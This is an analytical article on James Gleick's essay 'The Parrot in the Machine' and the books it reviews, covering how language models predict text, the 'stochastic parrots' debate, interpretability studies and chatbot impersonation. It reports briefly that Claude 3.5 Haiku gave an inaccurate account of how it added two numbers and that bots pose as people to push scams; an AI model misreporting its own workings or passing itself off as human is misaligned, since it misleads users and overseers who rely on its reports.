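# James Gleick's "The Parrot in the Machine" and Bender and Hanna's The AI Con

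## What did Gleick publish, and what is The AI Con about?

"The Parrot in the Machine" is an essay by the American science writer James Gleick about chatbots and the industry that sells them. *The New York Review of Books* published it in July 2025 as a review of two books: *The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, and *The Line: AI and the Future of Personhood*, by the legal scholar James Boyle. Gleick sides with Bender and Hanna. He argues, as they do, that chatbots assemble likely words without understanding them, and that the concern now should be how easily such software passes for a person.

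### Publication and authors

Sources give different dates for Gleick's essay. It appeared in the issue dated 24 July 2025, where a retailer's contents list, Issues Magazine Shop's *The New York Review of Books, July 24, 2025*, lists it as "The Life of AI". The essay was already out by 3 July, presumably online, because McCarty (2025) recommended it by title and quoted its subtitle that day in *AI and digital humanities*, a post to the Humanist mailing list. Gleick's site has the full text under the heading *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, with a closing note that gives 25 July as the date of first publication. That looks like a mistake, and 24 July is the date to cite.

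People often describe the essay as a review of *The AI Con* alone, understandably, since Boyle does not appear until well past halfway. Harper published *The AI Con* in the United States on 13 May 2025, according to Kirkus Reviews, and The Bodley Head published it in Britain the same month. MIT Press published Boyle's *The Line* in 2024.

Gleick studied English and linguistics at Harvard and worked for ten years at *The New York Times*. He knew the history behind chatbots before he wrote about them. His book closest to this subject, *The Information* (2011), is a history of information theory, the mathematics of messages that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. In *The Life of Information*, Davis (2011) described the book's theme as the rise of a habit of seeing all kinds of processes, including thinking, as the handling of information.

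Bender is a computational linguist and professor at the University of Washington. She was lead author of the 2021 paper that nicknamed language models "stochastic parrots", the source of Gleick's title. Hanna was a senior research scientist on Google's Ethical AI team and now directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. In 2022 they went on a livestream to critique a very long blog post by Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas. They had planned on an hour but needed several sessions, which turned into a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. They finished the book in September 2024, according to KQED's autumn 2025 interview *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, so they were writing about that year's chatbots.

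### How a large language model produces text

Gleick opens with a 1950 experiment in which Claude Shannon chose a passage from a book of detective stories and asked his wife Betty, also a mathematician, to guess it letter by letter. She got T, H and E, then missed three in a row, and Shannon corrected each miss before they went on. By the end she had guessed 69 percent of the letters correctly. Someone who knows English well knows many of its statistical patterns without noticing.

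A large language model plays the same game at vast scale. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and its basic task is to estimate which piece of text comes next. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. In an example from *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a user asks how machine learning relates to epistemology, and the answer so far ends with "the process of knowledge". The next tokens are "acquisition", a comma, "justification", another comma, "and", and "understanding". At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

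Developers train the model by feeding it real text and penalizing it according to the probability $p$ that it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is $-\log p$, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The developers then adjust the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeat this over an enormous body of text. How low the penalty gets depends in an almost law-like way on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computing power, which largely explains why companies kept building bigger models.

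A network that has had only this training, called a base model, mostly just continues text. It may answer a question with five more questions, because lists of questions exist on the web, and it reproduces the falsehoods and abuse in its training data. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes. They first train the model, still on next-token prediction, on good examples of instructions paired with the responses people wanted. Then human annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to give higher scores to the responses people would prefer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that only the difference between two scores matters, so the annotators don't have to agree on an absolute scale. Finally, the developers adjust the language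 model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Besides rewards based on human taste, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) lists rewards that a program can verify automatically, such as those for a correct sum or code that passes its tests. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, developers increasingly look to post-training for gains in ability. Gleick describes an "unseen army" of people who mark output as good or bad but leaves out automatic checking, which makes his picture of a machine that is "just predicting" a little too simple. A post-trained chatbot still emits one token at a time, but its probabilities reflect what raters liked and what a checker accepted as well as what text usually comes next.

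### What Bender and Hanna argue

Bender and Hanna begin *The AI Con* (2025) by arguing that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term, used by sellers who stand to profit if people believe their software resembles a person. Calculators are better than anyone at arithmetic, but nobody sells them as AI. Bender and Hanna prefer to speak of automation and ask what a given system automates. It may decide who gets bail or a loan, classify inputs such as faces, recommend films, transcribe speech or translate text, or generate text and images. Calling all of these "AI" makes each seem more impressive by association with the others. If a photo-sharpening tool and a program that chats about anything are both "AI", people will more readily accept "AI" that identifies likely reoffenders. Bender and Hanna do approve of some uses, including modern spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists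 which part of a scan needs a closer look.

Bender (2026) gives the current form of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence*, an Oxford encyclopedia article preprinted in January and published in June. She traces the phrase to a 1955 grant proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues, including Shannon. She argues that they needed a label for a mixed set of projects and some distance from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. They also presented the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence as a "conjecture", which spared them from having to support it. Bender declines to define the term and instead describes what people do with it: name a research field, model the mind, impress an audience, hide labour, concentrate power and avoid blame. A good example of avoiding blame is the Albanian prime minister's announcement in September 2025 that a chatbot, Diella, would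 count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. Bender reasons that software can make those decisions if they are purely mechanical, but that if they take judgment, which she thinks far more likely, elected officials are shirking a duty.

The weakest step in the article is Bender's claim that the technologies called AI are all separate, purpose-built systems, and that the appearance of one flexible thing behind them is an illusion. This is plainly right for a chess program and a face matcher. It fits chatbots badly, because a single large language model translates, writes code, drafts essays and answers medical questions, well or badly, and nobody built it for just one of those jobs.

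Bender and Hanna have a ruder name for language models, "synthetic text extruding machines". Bender told KQED that she chose "extrude" because it is a little gross. The insult rests on a claim from linguistics. A word has a form, which is its spelling or sound, and a meaning, which is what a speaker uses it to convey. In Bender's view, a language model handles only the forms, and the reader supplies the meaning. People understand a sentence by using what they know of the speaker to work out what that speaker must have meant, and they do this by reflex, even when nobody meant anything. In *Beyond the Hype*, their short summary of the book, Bender and Hanna call this the parlor trick behind the present wave of hype. This account of readers is persuasive, but it cannot settle what goes on inside the machine, since people would imagine a mind behind fluent text whether or not there was one.

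The trick also hides workers. The AI Con says that "AI is always people". Companies train AI on text and pictures that people made, often without paying them or asking permission. Other people, many of them in poorer countries, label data, moderate content and test chatbots for abusive output. Some remotely drive vehicles that companies advertise as fully automatic. Bender cites a 2020 industry estimate that data work takes about 80 percent of the effort in a machine-learning product.

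Bender and Hanna expect AI to make jobs worse more than to eliminate them. Their main example is the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, the union of Hollywood screenwriters. Publishers Weekly's *The AI Con* (2025) summarises the writers' complaint that studios could hand them a machine-made script and pay the lower rate for a rewrite, even when the changes amounted to a new script. The software only has to be good enough to justify hiring people back on worse terms.

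Bender and Hanna similarly worry that in public services, poorer people get chatbots while richer people keep their doctors, teachers and lawyers, and that governments use the promise of automation to justify cuts. They point to the head of Health AI at Google, who boasted of the company's medical model but said he would not want it used in his own family's care.

The opening chapter describes cases in which, according to Bender and Hanna, someone oversold a system, others believed the pitch, and people got hurt. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driver's licence to footage of a theft. In 2020 an algorithm gave British students exam grades based partly on how earlier pupils at their schools had done, until protests forced the government to withdraw them. In 2023 a lawyer, Steven Schwartz, filed a brief with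 precedents that ChatGPT had made up. These harms are real, and the pattern is useful to know. But most of the cases involve face recognition, grading formulas, machine translation or self-driving cars, and only a few involve language models. Bender and Hanna themselves advise keeping the types of automation apart, and by that standard the failures of face recognition are weak evidence about chatbots.

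Bender and Hanna argue that warnings of AI catastrophe are part of the same sales pitch as promises of abundance. The book opens in late 2023 at a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, asked those present for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI wipes out humanity. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender told KQED that boosters and doomers agree that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about how the story ends. Both stories make the product sound powerful and draw attention away from present harms, such as the Detroit arrests and the carbon that data centres emit. Boosters and doomers do share that premise, but this doesn't make it false, and not everyone who warns of catastrophe has something to sell. The book says the forum included Yoshua Bengio, an award-winning AI researcher, and Stuart Russell, a computer science professor, as well as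 staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. The charge of hype is more convincing against a company that advertises its own danger than against an academic who wants the work slowed down.

The book closes with advice. In a May 2025 interview with GeekWire, Bender listed the questions she would ask about any product: what it automates, how its makers built it, whose labour went into it and on what pay, and whether they tested it on the task it is meant to do. She and Hanna want laws on disclosure, accountability and personal data, and union contracts that let workers refuse synthetic text and images, as the screenwriters won in 2023. Individuals can practise "strategic refusal", or laugh, which the two call "ridicule as praxis". Bender accepts automatic transcription if the user can check the result, but she told KQED that she sees no reasonable use for a chatbot like ChatGPT, which is further than many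 readers will go. She argues that even a correct answer cuts people off from the sources and from one another, since someone who asks a chatbot about a medical problem will not find the forum of fellow patients that a search may turn up.

### Gleick's line of argument

Much of the essay is reporting. Gleick recounts Shannon's experiment, the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the money that followed it. He also relays Bender and Hanna's case against the term AI, Boyle's view that society will have to redraw or defend the line between persons and things, and particular failures such as a *Chicago Sun-Times* summer reading list from May 2025 on which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. Other statements are his own. He writes that the software's cleverness consists of predicting the next word or phrase, with some randomness, and that this is "all it is". Just after explaining what Bender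 and Hanna mean by hype, he states flatly, without citing evidence there, that language models do not think or understand and cannot form mental models of the world or of themselves. He asserts that chatbots rearrange earlier writing without rising above it, and that AI with sentience or consciousness remains science fiction. His main conclusion, also his own, is that impersonation is the greatest danger for now, ahead of any future bigotry against machines. He argues that programmers build in a lie when they make software speak in the first person, that fake authors and fake accounts already crowd the internet, and that companies are using the same systems for decisions about bail, loans and illness. He ends with Alan Turing's imitation game, the 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for human in conversation. Gleick concludes that machines can now do that, and that their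 success proves people can be fooled.

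## Does predicting the next word rule out understanding?

Gleick traces today's chatbots to a guessing game Claude Shannon played with his wife, Betty. The game explains well what a language model is for, but it gives less support to Gleick's conclusion that a machine which predicts text understands nothing.

### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, published in January 1951, Shannon wanted to know how predictable English is. He had a subject guess a passage one symbol at a time, leaving out punctuation and counting the space as a 27th letter. After "the", she missed the R, O and O of "room", then guessed everything correctly up to the end of "was". She missed every letter of "not". Later she missed the first three letters of "reading", then guessed the next ten symbols correctly, finishing that word and supplying all of "lamp". In total, she guessed 89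 of 129 symbols correctly, or 69 percent. Most misses came at the start of a word or syllable, where several continuations were still possible.

Gleick tells this accurately, including the three misses in a row, which The Hedgehog Review (2023) counts as two. Shannon doesn't name the guesser in his paper, but he thanks "Mrs. Mary E. Shannon" (Betty) for help with the experiments.

The 69 percent doesn't yet measure information, so Shannon had the subject keep guessing until correct and recorded how many guesses each symbol took. On a passage of 102 symbols, the subject needed one guess for 79 of them and more than five for only eight. Replacing each symbol with its number of guesses turns the text into a string of mostly 1s. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn that string back into the passage. So the string holds the same information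 as the text, but its many 1s make it easier to see how little that is.

Let $q_i$ be the share of symbols that took $i$ guesses. Shannon showed that the information per letter is at most $-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$ bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. For a perfect guesser, it is at least $\sum_i i(q_i - q_{i+1}) \log_2 i$ bits. In samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, a subject who knew the previous 100 letters guessed the next symbol on the first try 80 times in 100. The upper and lower bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter, compared with 4.76 if all 27 symbols were equally likely. Shannon acknowledged a good deal of sampling error, but most of what we write is clearly redundant.

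Developers still measure language models this way. The training penalty, $-\log p$, is in bits if the logarithm is to base 2, and its average over a long text measures how well the model plays Shannon's game.

Shannon's 1951 paper measured what a person knew about English and didn't generate text, so Gleick is slightly off when he writes that ChatGPT extends its letter-by-letter method. Shannon's method for generating text is in his 1948 paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He opened a book at random, picked a word, looked for the same word on another page, copied the word that followed it, and repeated this with the new word. One result begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer", and nobody would say that this procedure understands anything.

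Betty Shannon understood what she was reading, and this surely helped her predict the text. She had just read that a room was not very light, and she knew that people read by lamps. The best predictor in Gleick's story is therefore someone who knows what the words mean. Her example shows that predicting text is compatible with understanding it, though not that a machine predictor understands it too. It also shows that we can't tell from a prediction score how the predictor gets its answers.

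### What the parrots paper argued

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) devote most of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to the downsides of building ever larger language models. They cite an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for a good network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They ask whether people in the Maldives or Sudan should suffer floods as a result of such emissions when nobody is building similar models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

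They also object to the training text. OpenAI gathered the data for GPT-2, an early model, by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men. Cleaning the data can make the imbalance worse. The makers of one large web collection threw out every page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, which removed pornography but also a lot of writing by gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues want developers to gather only as much text as they can document, because nobody can describe such a huge collection after the fact.

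Bender and colleagues also worried that too much research effort was being wasted on getting models to beat tests of language understanding. They flatly denied that any understanding was taking place, and cited experiments showing that the models relied on accidental clues in the questions. Those experiments are good evidence about BERT, a Google model from 2018, and its relatives, but they can't establish much about later models.

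The parrot appears only in the second half, alongside the argument that readers supply the meaning of machine text. Bender repeats this argument in *The AI Con*. According to Bender and colleagues, a language model has no intention to communicate and no model of the world or of the reader, because its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". The model stitches words together according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning".

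They fear that people will mistake this text for the words of someone accountable for it. They cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

Bender and colleagues deny that a language model has any model of the world. They support this only with a premise about the training data, but the dispute is about whether a network can build such a model from text.

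### Gleick's version of the paper and its aftermath

Gleick writes that the paper's authors "particularly objected" to claims that a language model was, or could be, sentient. This is a mistake, because the paper doesn't discuss sentience. The passage he quotes in support is about readers supplying meaning. The big public argument about sentience came a year later, in 2022, over Google's chatbot LaMDA.

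Gleick is also imprecise about what happened at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team. The dispute was over a draft, and both women had left before the paper came out in March 2021, but Gleick places the controversy after the paper. He also writes that both refused an order to take their names off it. Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a profile of Bender for *New York* magazine, reports that Google approved the paper, then changed its mind and told its employees to remove their names. Several did, Gebru refused, and Mitchell signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

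Accounts of Gebru's exit on 2 December 2020 conflict. Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, told staff that the paper fell below Google's standard, that it ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias, and that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions. In a reply reprinted in Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*, Gebru wrote "I hadn't resigned" and said she had asked for conditions and meant to discuss them after her vacation. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft obtained from Bender. The draft had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, though it described them as insufficient. That makes Dean's complaint about missing literature look weak, although he may have had particular papers in mind.

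Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, citing breaches of its conduct and security rules. She and Gebru both told the press they believed the company was retaliating. Gleick's phrase "resigned or were fired" reflects the disagreement over how Gebru left, but it doesn't distinguish her case from Mitchell's.

He also writes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "responded to the paper" with the tweet "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Weil dates the tweet to 4 December 2022, four days after the release of ChatGPT and 21 months after the paper. By then the phrase had become a slogan, and Altman was joking about the slogan rather than responding to the paper.

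### The octopus

Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had made the case about meaning more carefully the year before, in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding, 2020). They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, which pairs expressions $E$ with the intentions $I$ people use them to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intention from it. They argue that a model trained only on expressions has no way to learn the intentions paired with them.

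They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at patterns, and it eventually predicts B's replies well enough to cut in and impersonate B. A notices nothing until a bear attacks her and she asks what to do with the sticks she has. The octopus can't help her because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

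The story assumes its conclusion by giving the octopus so little to learn from. Two people's small talk may never mention bears, but a large language model is trained on hunting manuals, park-safety leaflets and thousands of stories about bears, and current chatbots answer A's question sensibly. Bender and Koller tried a version of the question on GPT-2 in an appendix and got useless replies, which suggests that they expected models' performance to support their argument. They can still answer that good advice isn't proof of meaning, since the chatbot may be passing on what other people meant. But they could say this however good the advice got, so it is no longer a prediction about performance.

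Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, told Weil that meaning doesn't have to be a link between a word and a thing. He has proposed that a word's meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears. On that view, the octopus had learned at least some meaning. But when Weil asked him to define meaning, he said, "Honestly, I think that's difficult." Weil points out that Manning has a stake in an AI investment fund, but that bears more on his enthusiasm for the products than on whether he is right about semantics.

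### From "that's all it is" to "do not think"

Gleick never sets out his reasoning in one place, but he seems to argue that because a chatbot only predicts the next word, it can't think, understand, or form models of the world or of itself.

The claim that all a language model does is predict the next word is a fair description of its output, which comes one token at a time, but it needs evidence as a description of what happens inside. Training improves the network's predictions, but nobody specifies how the network should make them. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective novel that stops just before the murderer's name. The surest way to predict the next word is to work out who did it. But a network might also learn that the murderer in this sort of novel is usually the doctor, and predict passably well without understanding the plot. Both methods count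 as next-word prediction, so we can't tell which one a model uses just from knowing that it predicts words.

Post-training also weakens the premise, because developers then reward a model for pleasing raters and passing automatic checks. The checks especially matter for Bender and Koller's argument. When a check runs a piece of code, the network gets feedback on whether the code works, which is not a fact about how people string words together. Language models have since solved open problems in mathematics, which is hard to describe as rearranging old text.

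None of this proves understanding, since human raters may simply reward answers that sound wise. Bender and colleagues had also considered systems that steer a language model towards certain topics or styles, and in a footnote they deny that steering gives it communicative intent. Their test is whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of its output. That is a good question to ask a company, but the answer depends on law and custom, so two copies of the same network could get different results if only one had an accountable owner.

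### Looking inside the networks

The clearest evidence against the general inference comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it the board. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probe was wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for a probe trained on a network with random parameters.

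A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the network's internal activity to flip a disc in its representation of the board. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. Othello is a very simple setting, but the network formed an internal model of the board even though it was trained only to predict the next item in a sequence.

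In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied one of the company's own chatbot models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simpler stand-in for the network with parts that are easier to interpret, traced how those parts influenced one another, and tested their interpretation by changing activity in the original network. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas on the way to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". So the model was combining two facts, not just recalling a stored answer.

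The rhyming experiment bears more directly on Gleick's description. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added features for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model still produced one token at a time, but it chose earlier tokens partly to reach a later one.

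The results warrant caution because Anthropic was studying its own product, and the team reported that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the interventions are hard to explain away, because when the researchers changed one internal element, the output changed as they had predicted.

Gleick also denies that language models can model themselves, and the evidence on this is more mixed. The same Anthropic team found features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and help determine whether the model answers or declines. This is a limited but useful kind of self-knowledge. But when Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one. That explanation came from what people write about arithmetic and had little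 to do with how the model had computed the sum.

Lindsey (2025) tested self-report more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, injected it into the model during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time at the most favourable settings. It almost never reported a thought when he had injected nothing, so its correct answers were probably not lucky guesses. But such a low success rate is a poor basis for believing what a chatbot says about its inner life, and the results don't show whether it feels anything.

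Other researchers have found networks that predict very well with a bad model of the world, or with none that anyone could recover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets, and it forecast their positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that has learned Newton's law. The predicted forces were wrong, and the formulas the team fitted to them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

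Vafa had earlier found the same kind of result with New York taxi routes. A network gave valid turn-by-turn directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers had roads that don't exist. When his team closed 1 percent of the streets, the network's accuracy fell to about 67 percent.

These strong results give good reason to doubt that a network must understand because it predicts well, but they don't show that a network trained to predict can't understand. Both networks were only predicting what came next, yet the Othello network learned to represent the board while the orbit network failed to learn Newton's law. What a network learns seems to depend on the data, the task and how much the right model of the system would help it predict. Both networks are also much smaller than those behind chatbots and were trained on much narrower data.

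Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued in a 2025 essay that they fail to build robust models of the world. His example is a chatbot that can recite the rules of chess and has read about countless games, yet still makes illegal moves. Marcus is criticizing the models' reliability, which is what matters for many purposes. But a chatbot with a patchy, unstable model of the chessboard still has some capacity to model things. Gleick claims that language models have none, which is wrong as a general statement.

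Gleick could reply that understanding requires a body or an intention to communicate, and that the experiments on Othello and rabbits don't show that models have either. But then he would need to argue for that requirement, and his argument would no longer rest on next-word prediction.

### "We are, in fact, machines"

Gleick partly recognises the difficulty but does not pursue it. He remarks that Altman's tweet "wasn't quite as childish as it sounds" and compares it to a line from the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who thought the real question was whether men think. He adds that one way to settle whether machines can be sentient is to observe that "we are, in fact, machines".

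This concession weakens Gleick's argument more than he acknowledges. If people are machines and people think, then a mechanical description of something can't by itself show that it doesn't think. A brain could also be described as just cells that fire when their inputs are strong enough. Gleick can consistently hold that thinking machines are possible and that chatbots aren't among them, but he has to name what chatbots lack, and saying that they only predict words doesn't do that.

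Bender won't concede this. She told Weil that people who call humans stochastic parrots want so badly to believe in the machines that they are willing to "devalue" themselves to match. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't answer Skinner, since someone can think highly of people and still believe they are made of parts that follow physical laws.

Gleick makes a better argument only in passing, when he writes that chatbots have "no sensory perception, no tether to reality". This is a real difference between a person and a program that has learned from text, and it doesn't depend on prediction. But engineers can reduce it, and several chatbots could already take in images and sound when the essay appeared.

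## Why does Gleick fear impersonation more than injustice to machines?

If chatbots have no minds, as Gleick believes, nobody can wrong them. The other book he reviews, *The Line*, is about what happens if that changes. Gleick admires the book but thinks impersonation is a more urgent problem.

### The line between persons and things

In *The Line*, Boyle agrees with Gleick that today's chatbots aren't conscious, but he asks how people will respond when a later machine has a more credible claim to consciousness. The line of his title separates persons, who have moral and legal rights, from everything that people may buy, sell or destroy. In the introduction, which he posted online as *Read An Excerpt From The Line*, he uses his chicken as an example. He may sell it, eat it or dress it up as Napoleon, and nobody thinks it should vote.

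Rainie (2025), in *The Line We Are Compelled to Confront*, reports a keynote in which Boyle recalled that we have denied personhood to other people because of their sex or race. British abolitionists in the 1780s used a seal showing a kneeling slave in chains and the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Boyle asks how we would answer if a computer or a human-animal hybrid asked us the same question. He also raises the opposite worry, that sympathy might lead us to see a person in "a clever chatbot" or to give rights to machines that go on to destroy us.

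When Boyle first wrote about AI and personhood, in 2011, most of the law professors and judges who read him took it for science fiction. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing whether the chatbot LaMDA could be made to produce hateful speech, told *The Washington Post* that he thought it was sentient. Boyle thinks Lemoine was entirely wrong, and he quotes Bender on our habit of imagining a mind behind machine text. But he also quotes a software engineer who had thought Lemoine "completely bonkers" and then fell in love with a chatbot despite knowing how it worked. Boyle takes such cases as a sign that the dispute over personhood has begun.

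Gleick expects the pressure to make machines legal persons to come from two sources, which he calls empathy and efficiency. Someone listening to the bot that keeps their grandmother company might start to wonder whether they are treating it rightly. Businesses and courts may find it convenient to treat a machine as a legal person that can be sued when a self-driving car leaves the road, or that can sign contracts and pay bills. Corporations became legal persons for reasons of efficiency, because it was useful for them to be able to own things, borrow, sue and be sued.

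Lee (2026), in *The Rise of Synthetic Entities*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Boyle's book, shows how badly this precedent can turn out. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution was meant to protect freed slaves, but corporations used it to protect themselves in cases such as *Santa Clara* in 1886. Lee fears a repeat, in which a company gets its software recognised as a person and then blames the software for whatever goes wrong. He also thinks Boyle trusts empathy too much, since a designer can choose a voice and face that make people feel sorry for a product.

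Gleick gives corporate personhood one sentence, calling it a fiction "at which it is reasonable to take offense". He passes over the part of Boyle's book that he can't answer with his argument. He can say that a chatbot has no claim on our sympathy because it has no mind, but corporations were given rights even though they have no minds either.

### Counterfeit humans

In *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, Gleick calls Boyle's book "cogent and well-argued" but says that, for now, a new bigotry against machines is not the greatest danger. He wants us to deal first with "the opposite problem", software that passes for people. Boyle had already warned about that problem, so he and Gleick disagree mainly about which problem to deal with first.

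Gleick's first example is the word "I", which he calls a lie that programmers build into chatbots. He quotes Google's Gemini, which told users that it would never "deliberately" share anything inaccurate and that they could use Google Search while it worked on improving. Gleick objects that people do the improving. He is right about that sentence, but it misleads people by claiming intentions or efforts that the software may not have, not by using the pronoun. A talking lift could announce "I am going up" without misleading anyone.

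He then turns to software-written books that sellers on Amazon present as human work. The supposed authors have invented profiles and reviews, and libraries have bought some of the books. On X, bots push cryptocurrency scams and pose as flirtatious women. Gleick gives no figures, so it's hard to judge the scale, but these are plain cases of fraud because buyers would act differently if they knew the truth.

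His last example, an Instagram character called Liv, is different. Meta presented Liv as a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller" and posted fake pictures of her children. Gleick dates the account to early 2025, but Meta launched it in 2023 and took it down in early 2025, when people noticed it. Meta had also labelled the account as AI. Karen Attiah of *The Washington Post* knew that Liv was a bot and still asked it how it expected to improve when its makers hadn't hired Black people. Gleick says the illusion is hard to resist. He may be right, but Attiah could also have been questioning the bot to expose the company behind it.

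Gleick uses "impersonation" for two separate problems. The first is deception, as when a reader buys a machine-written book under a false name, and an honest label would fix it. The second is that some people respond to software as a person even when they know it is software, which a label would not change.

### Automation and government

Gleick writes that the online world is "not where the money is". Investors want to sell systems that replace employees. Gleick lists teaching, diagnosis, bail, loans, insurance claims, legal drafting and attack drones among the tasks AI already performs. He calls it reckless to replace "sentient employees" with AI when no human checks the output.

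This rule works well for bail but poorly for tasks like sorting support tickets, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. It also assumes that the human will check, which an overworked clerk may not. We want a person to decide on bail because a person can notice an odd case and answer for the decision, and these reasons have little to do with sentience. Much of the list has nothing to do with impersonation either, since a program that scores loan applications doesn't pretend to be anybody. If unchecked decisions of this kind are as dangerous as Gleick suggests, they may well be more dangerous than the counterfeit humans he ranks first.

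Gleick's claims about policy are mostly accurate, though one has gone out of date. President Trump did rescind Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Gleick says the order was to provide labels and watermarks for machine-made content, which slightly overstates it, because it mainly told the Commerce Department to develop guidance on them.

He also writes that House Republicans "are trying" to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove that provision, and Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July. Gleick's sentence was probably true when he wrote it, but the attempt had failed more than three weeks before the issue's date.

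Gleick's most telling political example is Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who told senators at his confirmation hearing about an AI nurse that he said nobody could distinguish from a human and that diagnosed as well as any doctor. Gleick calls this false. Kennedy also treated two unrelated abilities as one, since software can sound exactly like a nurse and still get the diagnosis wrong.

### Can both dangers be real?

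Boyle's worry and Gleick's are compatible. A society can wrongly treat one machine as a person and wrongly deny that status to another, or make the two mistakes at different times. Gleick's "for now" allows for this. He is also reasonable to treat impersonation as more urgent, because fake humans have already cheated people, while the evidence that any chatbot can suffer is very weak.

The two problems are also connected. Lee's designer who engineers sympathy is doing what Gleick complains of, and the result could be a legal person that nobody should have created. An issue of Nicholas Thompson's newsletter, *Source*, relays a dilemma that also links them. Either chatbots aren't conscious, and companies manipulate their customers whenever a chatbot says "I", or they are conscious, and the companies have treated them monstrously. The first half is too strong, as the talking lift shows, but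 the dilemma makes it awkward for a company to hint that its product might be conscious while selling subscriptions to it.

Some remedies for one mistake make the other harder to avoid. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to deny having feelings. That protects users if the denial is true, but if it's false, the company has removed evidence that the chatbot has them. Requiring software to disclose that it is software doesn't have this problem, because it leaves open whether the software has feelings.

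### Is the Turing test "done"?

Gleick ends by declaring that "The Turing test is done". In Alan Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a man pretending to be a woman, and tries to tell which is which. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place, but he set no pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the often-quoted figures come from a separate prediction about machines around 2000. Turing guessed that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly.

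Gleick cites no experiment, but he could have cited "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test", which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, released in March 2025. The journal version is titled *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online panel. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, knowing that one was a machine, and then had to pick the human. If judges couldn't tell the machine from a person, they would pick it half the time.

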